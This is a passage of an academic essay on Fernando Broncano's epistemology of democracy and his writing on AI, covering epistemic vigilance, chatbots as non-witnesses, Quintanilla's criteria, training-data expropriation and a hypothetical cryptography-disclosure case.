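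Broncano thinks the conflict behind this proposal has been part of democracy from the beginning. In the synopsis, he describes the trial of Socrates as a clash between the demand for correct decisions and the demand that citizens decide together. Plato drew an anti-democratic lesson from the trial, and Moreno Pestaña even says that Plato built his theory of knowledge to distort and ridicule what democratic Athens did.

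Broncano answers that the Athenians respected experts but thought common knowledge essential to deliberation, because it spread what the experts knew. Plato describes something like this in the *Protagoras*. When the assembly discusses ships, it listens only to shipbuilders, but when it discusses how to govern the city, a carpenter or a shoemaker may speak. Broncano also sides with critics of epistocracy who hold that democratic societies know better than any system that restricts participation based on knowledge.

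Athens is imperfect evidence for this claim. It excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners from its assembly, which therefore never heard most of what the city's people knew. The historian Josiah Ober argues that Athens nevertheless did better than Sparta and the Persian empire, but its success could also have had other causes, such as its silver mines and navy.

Another argument, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, is mathematical. Suppose that voters choose between two options, that each has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one, and that they judge independently. A majority of 11 voters will then be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Adding voters therefore helps only if each is more likely than not to be right.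 The deceptions in *Puntos ciegos* undermine both assumptions, because propaganda lowers each voter's chance of being right and makes people err together. The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies more on diversity than on numbers, since people who think differently can notice one another's mistakes.

### Broncano changes his defence of democracy

Corbí reads *Conocimiento expropiado* as a defence of radical democracy based more on its epistemic advantages than on morality. In his 2026 article, Broncano criticises defences of this type. He finds it hard to show by evidence that decisions turn out better because they are democratic, whatever the theorems imply. He also applies Linda Zagzebski's coffee machine objection to democracy. If only good decisions matter, democracy is worth no more than the decisions it produces, and anyone who finds a more efficient method may replace it.

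Broncano does not think democracy is simply good in itself either. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that it is, because it lets all citizens see that their society treats them as equals. Broncano replies that voting for representatives is not the same as governing, and that people with equal votes can have very unequal power. He adds that if democracy had intrinsic value, people wronged by a democratic government ought to be a little less angry about it. This second reply is weak, because many people do think an unfair law is worse if a dictator imposes it, and they can think so without liking the law.

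Broncano proposes instead that both knowledge and democracy acquired their value through history, as people who depended on one another came to hold each other responsible. He compares this with skill at football, which matters a great deal to millions of people although it may have begun with a children's game. His account of knowledge draws on the philosopher Edward Craig, who imagined a state of nature in which people needed reliable informants and so came to value those who knew. This explains how we came to value knowledge and democracy, but it does not yet show that we are right to value them. Broncano says that capital also acquired its value through history, and he is surely not endorsing capital by saying so.

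His account of citizenship gives him a more direct reason. He follows the political theorist Eric Beerbohm, who sees democracy as a way of sharing responsibility for what a state does. On this view, citizens are responsible for whether they take part, for beliefs that affect others, and for the power they give their representatives. Broncano admits that Brennan is right about citizens' biases and says that democracy should not require heroes. He thinks it does need a way to judge which kinds of blindness are inexcusable and which biases harm other people.

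He also replies to the epistocrats that much public ignorance results from deliberate concealment in political, economic and even scientific institutions, and that powerful groups are themselves ignorant of how subordinate groups live. The first point explains why voters are misinformed but does not make their choices any better. The second is a stronger objection to Brennan's proposal. A test of political knowledge would probably cover constitutions and budgets, not what it is like to depend on a public hospital that refuses to treat you. Whoever wrote the test would decide what counts as knowledge, which is the power that Broncano questions in *Puntos ciegos*.

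### Risk and vigilance

In the 2026 article, Broncano adds the concept of risk. He uses the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk, where people attribute a possible loss to a decision, and danger, where they attribute it to an outside cause. The same event can be both. A company that sells a drug after a hurried trial takes a risk, while patients who know nothing about the trial face a danger. Telling the patients about the trial shows them that somebody made a decision and can be held responsible for it, though it does not make the drug safer.

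Broncano analyses risk in terms of the possible harm or gain, how far people can control or estimate it, and how much is at stake. Risk becomes epistemic when bad luck beyond a person's control threatens what she knows about something important. Because risk includes possible gains, people cannot avoid it by refusing to believe or decide anything. Luhmann holds that people are also responsible for the results of not acting.

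Broncano concludes that democracy can be a system of epistemic vigilance, in which people watch collectively for error and deception and demand that those who cause harm answer for it. He takes the term from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues, who think that humans tend to trust one another but also develop ways of checking who deserves trust. People can stop using these checks where everybody hears the same official message and nobody may dissent, and disagreement prompts them to start again. When people from another social position object to what everyone else takes for granted, they draw attention to what is at stake. Broncano, following Medina, calls this epistemic friction. It should also apply to claims made for a good cause. Generalisations such as "women are more empathetic" may help to resist prejudice, but Broncano warns that they also carry a high epistemic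 risk.

This defence is more modest than the one in the 2020 book. Broncano no longer needs democracies to reach the right answer more often than their rivals, only to give people who suffer from a wrong answer the means to say so and be heard. The defence partly continues his earlier argument, since he had already called for epistemic responsibility at the foundations of democracy in the synopsis. He also gives activism the place that Medina found missing, because protest groups and their allies now do much of the watching. But he says almost nothing about ownership now, and vigilance alone does not give patients access to drugs they cannot afford.

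He may not have escaped his own objection. If democracy is valuable because it strengthens vigilance, an efficient board of inspectors might serve equally well. His best reply would be that inspectors can watch on people's behalf but cannot replace their right to hold others to account, just as being given a correct answer cannot replace being able to find out for oneself. On this view, vigilance is part of democracy rather than a separate product of it.

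Broncano notes that dominant groups also use vigilance, in their case to stop the people they dominate from forming an organised account of their situation, so resistance has to take indirect forms. Elected governments do something similar to people who reveal their secrets. The United States imprisoned Manning and charged Snowden, and officials defended both decisions as protection against danger. To decide whether the leakers or the officials were protecting the public, Broncano would again need to say which secrets a democracy may justifiably keep.

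## Technology companies and AI systems

Broncano published both books before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In his synopsis of the second, he links its title to what he sees as the expropriation of common resources in the "knowledge society", but gives no example from the technology industry. His examples from the industry appear in *Technological sovereignties*, an essay he wrote for the city magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis* in October 2020, when the pandemic had pushed universities online.

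Spanish universities quickly adopted Blackboard, which stored their data on Amazon's servers. They used it for teaching, while managers met on Google Meet or Zoom. Few people used Jitsi Meet, an open-source alternative that needs no account. Yet the commercial services depended on open technologies, such as the internet's protocols and the Linux operating system. Broncano writes that huge companies have used this shared technology to build an environment where they appropriate the "big data" people generate by communicating.

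The American writer Lewis Mumford suspected that some technologies lead to authoritarian societies. Broncano takes this suspicion seriously but thinks much depends on who owns a technology and what they use it for. He compares the platform companies to the East India companies, which colonised much of the world while political philosophers were writing about the state. He concludes that citizens cannot govern themselves without technological sovereignty, a joint say over the technologies they live with, and that such sovereignty requires a fair distribution of knowledge.

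His own example suggests that it requires more than knowledge. The universities could have used Jitsi's code, which anyone may read and copy, but they would have needed servers and staff to run it at scale. The companies' advantage was their machines and the data they collected.

### Why a chatbot is not a witness

Broncano (2025), in *Aspectos epistemológicos del uso de grandes modelos en inteligencia artificial*, argues that people deciding whether to trust a chatbot should not think of it as someone telling them something. Philosophers who studied the internet had reason to start from testimony, because people wrote the Wikipedia entries and anonymous posts, and people can give their word and answer for it. A large language model, which learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to produce more, cannot do this. Broncano hypothesizes that any authority its output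 has comes from the long process in which people and machines build and correct the model.

Broncano divides the development of an AI system into four stages. Developers first collect data, reliable and unreliable, from much of the web. Software then breaks the text into small units called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. At this point, the system is two steps away from the things the texts were about. In the third stage, the system is trained, partly under the supervision of engineers and hired workers. Finally, developers fine-tune it for particular tasks, such as translation.

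Broncano takes up Erich Prem's suggestion that a language model maps the texts it was trained on, not the world. Its output resembles fiction, which a novelist makes out of experiences, memories and other books. On this view, "hallucinations", such as references to books that do not exist, result from the way the system normally works. Broncano compares this to the way an idle search for woollen coats for chihuahuas may lead a person to spend days in an online world of dog food, puppy videos and adoption apps.

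But if a model only produces fiction, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it. To avoid this sceptical conclusion, Broncano turns to the extended mind, the idea that tools can be part of thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the best-known example, in which a man with a failing memory writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he uses it as other people use memory. Broncano applies the idea to a far larger system that includes the people who supply data, the engineers, the trainers, the users and the machines. He says the machines in this system really do make inferences and predictions, and people examine and correct them during training and use.

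Broncano would evaluate the whole system over time and for a particular purpose, rather than judge a model by one question and one answer. For example, a translation has to preserve the meaning of a text, while scientists and governments need to know whether the output is true. He treats the authority of such systems as fallible and under continual correction, a position between dogmatism and scepticism.

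A welcome moral consequence of this view is that doubting a chatbot wrongs nobody, whereas doubting a witness might wrong the witness. The view is less helpful to a user who has a single answer and must decide whether to act on it. She cannot judge whether that answer is right from the fact that the system improves each year. She needs to know how often the model makes mistakes on questions of this kind, or have another way to check.

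Broncano also overstates users' ability to correct AI systems. In both of his 2025 articles on AI, he writes as though users train the models by using them. But a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed during a conversation. The company may use conversations to train a later version, but it decides which corrections to include. Most people who notice an error in Broncano's hybrid system can only report it to the owner, whereas the man with the notebook can cross out a wrong address himself.

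His account also leaves it unclear who is responsible for an error. A witness is responsible for what she says, but when thousands of people help produce an answer, each can blame the others. Broncano notes that other philosophers of AI concentrate on responsibility and trust. He proposes a separate field of "technological epistemology", but it would still need to explain who is responsible for such errors.

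### *Tecnologías entrañables*

In *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, Broncano (2025) asks whether generative AI is the kind of technology that people should want. He uses ten criteria from Miguel Ángel Quintanilla, the philosopher who supervised his doctorate. Quintanilla calls technologies that meet them *entrañables*, which means something like "close to the heart", though he translates it as "engaging". Broncano calls his review of the criteria cursory, and most of his answers are mixed.

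| Criterion | Broncano's answer for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Open: people can get access to it and make it their own | The network's design is not open, but rules could open up training and updates |
| Versatile: it has alternative uses | It has many uses, though the training data limit how different they can be |
| Docile: users can control it | Prompts steer it, but it also generates things that users did not specify |
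| Limited: its consequences are foreseeable | Single results may be foreseeable, but the effect on society hardly is |
| Reversible: society can go back | People could destroy the data stores, but not the knowledge of how to build such systems |
| Recoverable: people can maintain it and recover its waste | The outputs are partly immaterial, but the infrastructure has enormous environmental costs |
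| Comprehensible: its design is transparent | The basic principles are fairly easy to learn, but companies keep the details secret |
| Participatory: it helps people cooperate | People supply the data, but perhaps not willingly |
| Sustainable: it saves energy and resources | The same environmental costs count against it |
| Socially responsible: it does not make the worst-off worse off | It could free people from the dullest work or exploit them in new ways |

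Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. A company could publish its model's architecture at any time, and a law could force it to, but it would still take research to fully understand what the billions of connections inside the network do. Broncano recognises both kinds of opacity and expects both to last.

Much of the article is about the "singularity", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted for 2045. Kurzweil used the term for the moment when machines surpass humanity's collective intelligence. Broncano discusses it because machines that set their own agenda could never be *entrañables*. He thinks machines are unlikely to do this, and describes four grades of general intelligence to explain why.

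The first grade of mind, which comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, requires that someone who can think that John is happy, and has the concept of sadness, can also think that John is sad. Broncano says language models appear to meet this condition, though he wants to test them on images and physical objects. A mind of the second grade also connects concepts with skills and emotions. At the third grade, it can judge its own chances of success and has an order of values, a sense of what matters and what would make a life not worth living. At the fourth, it has bodily experience and makes a story of its life that includes other people.

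Broncano accepts that a machine might reach the second grade and solve problems that no human brain could solve. He would still not call this the singularity, because the machine would lack the unity of a living subject.

Broncano wrote that the creativity of these machines was still largely human because they depended so much on the questions and corrections of users and trainers, but this part of his argument has dated quickly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to select and improve them. It found a way to multiply four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. People still chose the problem and wrote the tests, but nobody had to correct each attempt. Such results do less to challenge the higher grades, because those concern what it is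 to have a life. For the same reason, the higher grades cannot show that machines will remain under control, since a system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively without a body or a life story.

Broncano concludes that AI systems are intelligent, relatively autonomous tools within hybrid human-machine agency. In his view, human intelligence was already a hybrid because it combines living bodies with artefacts, feelings and shared memories. He therefore finds it more useful to ask how people and machines can work together than whether machines will overtake people. He argues that they often work together badly because critics judge the technology apart from the people who use it, and because companies race for a monopoly when they could build more modest tools for particular problems.

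### Safety, regulation and prediction

Broncano argues that people should fear the "dark powers" of other humans more than the machines. He worries that wars may become laboratories for new AI abilities, and that employers and sellers will use the technology for surveillance and control. He describes a machine whose agenda runs against human interests, but mainly to question how likely that is. His bibliography includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on that danger, but he does not discuss its arguments. Neither article considers how developers might test whether a model does what they intend, or whether they should ever pause development.

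Broncano discusses regulation only in outline. He mentions the European Union's work on a legal framework for AI and expects the outcome to depend on the balance of power between selfish interests and humanist or ecological ones. He wants legal transparency about how companies train models, about "the expropriation of data and content", and about uses that weaken people's abilities, even if companies keep their designs confidential. His larger aim is democratic control of cyberspace by the people who produce and maintain it. He does not say which body should inspect the companies or what it could make them do.

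*Profecía* (Broncano, 2026), his most recent comment on AI, reviews a book by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that predictions are conjectures that powerful people present as facts. Ancient oracles told rulers what they wanted to hear because the oracles' lives depended on it. In Broncano's summary, consultants and AI models now do the same with an appearance of objectivity, and their predictions are hidden exercises of power. He calls Véliz's diagnosis accurate and connects it with an essay by Niklas Luhmann about how modern societies lose the present by trying to conquer the future.

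The thesis fits some predictions much better than others. If a bank raises a borrower's interest rate because its model predicts that she will default, the higher rate may help cause the default, whereas a weather forecast does not affect the weather. Whether a prediction involves an exercise of power depends on who acts on it and whether the person it concerns can challenge it.

### Applying the theory: training data

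In the article on *tecnologías entrañables*, Broncano first asks whether people give companies their data willingly or companies expropriate it, and by the end he treats expropriation as a fact. He does not analyze the case using his four kinds of good (private, club, common and public), though one could.

Suppose a retired plumber explains on an open forum how to free a stuck boiler valve. Her explanation is a public good. A company copies it, along with billions of other texts, to train a model. Some of these texts come from Wikipedia, a common good whose editors set the rules. Others come from subscriber-only newspapers, which are club goods. The company may also use private conversations with its chatbot. It keeps the model's weights as a private good and sells access to the model as a club good.

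The plumber's explanation is still on the forum, so the company has not deprived anyone of it. She has lost any say in how the company uses it, but she gave up some of that say when she posted it for everyone to read. A greater loss could follow if people with stuck valves ask the chatbot instead, because fewer of them would visit the forum and fewer plumbers would answer there. The company would then be weakening the exchange through which people produced the knowledge. "Expropriation" would describe that better than it describes the copying, but whether forums decline this way has to be established case by case.

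Secrecy is a separate problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some criteria and added companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about their training data.

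Broncano's distinction between authority and mere power applies here, because the plumber can hardly accept an arrangement as legitimate if she cannot find out whether she is part of it. The company may reply that its data contain personal details, which is a good reason to hide individual records but not the names of the websites it copied. It may also want to keep its methods from competitors, which is a stronger reason for secrecy, but it could still show them to a public inspector under a duty of confidence. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though firms competing to build the most capable models may have more to lose.

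### Wide access, concentrated control

AI companies also spread knowledge on a scale that few public institutions can match. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask what a clause in her lease means, and then ask for a simpler explanation. This improves her epistemic position without changing her social position, which counts against Broncano's claim that a low social position usually worsens a person's epistemic position. She also gets more than a stock of facts, because she can ask her own questions. However, her landlord or a judge may still not listen to her.

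Companies that let people download their models give away more, because anyone with suitable computers can run such a model, alter it and keep using it even if the company stops offering it. This brings the model close to a public good. But users cannot tell from the weights alone what texts the developer used, and few could afford to train a similar model themselves.

Companies spread knowledge furthest when they publish their discoveries. Google DeepMind published AlphaEvolve's multiplication method, so anyone can check it, use it or try to improve it. In this case, a private company contributes to the "pollination" that Broncano values.

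These cases show that AI companies don't keep all their knowledge to themselves, but they are a weaker answer to Broncano's complaint about ownership. A company that publishes a discovery still decides which problems its best models work on and which of their results the public sees. This part of his theory can be tested too. Control would be spreading along with knowledge if downloadable models kept pace with the best private ones and universities could afford to train their own.

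### Applying the theory: a secret about cryptography

A hypothetical case in which secrecy may protect people also tests the theory. Suppose two American AI companies, while testing unreleased models, separately find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They tell the US government first, then announce that the weaknesses exist without naming the algorithms or revealing their methods. They add that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected.

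Broncano does not discuss such a case in his articles on AI. In his terms it is clearly enclosure, since the companies are using secrecy to keep knowledge from others. "Expropriation" fits less well. The models drew on mathematics that many people had developed, but if nobody else had these findings, the companies did not take them from anyone.

There is a good reason for the secrecy. Any number of people can use the same knowledge, which is an advantage with a drug or a proof but a danger with a method of attack, because a criminal in any country could use it before banks and hospitals had replaced their systems. People who find flaws in software often tell the maker first and publish only after there has been time for a repair. Broncano accepts that ignorance is not always an evil, and a temporary secret of this kind seems justified.

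The reason justifies keeping only part of the secret, and only for a limited time. A hospital that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell whether its records are at risk, although it can start moving to the newer standards. If two companies can find the weaknesses separately, a third may do so soon, perhaps in another country, so secrecy probably gives only a little time for repairs.

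The harder question is who should decide when the time is up. The companies understand the findings best, but they have reputations and customers to protect. The US government has to defend its own networks, but its intelligence agencies could use the weaknesses to read other people's messages. Other governments would see the findings only if the US government chose to share them, although their citizens use the same internet.

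In the terms Broncano borrows from Luhmann, the companies and the US government are taking a risk by deciding when to disclose, while everyone else faces a danger chosen by others. Epistemic vigilance would require that someone representing these people can examine the decision. Letting everyone see the findings would defeat the purpose of withholding them, and each extra person who sees them makes a leak more likely. A small panel of independent cryptographers from several countries could check the findings in confidence, set a date for disclosure and report afterwards on whether any government had used the weaknesses. People outside the United States would still depend on a secret, but the panel would give them some reason to accept it.
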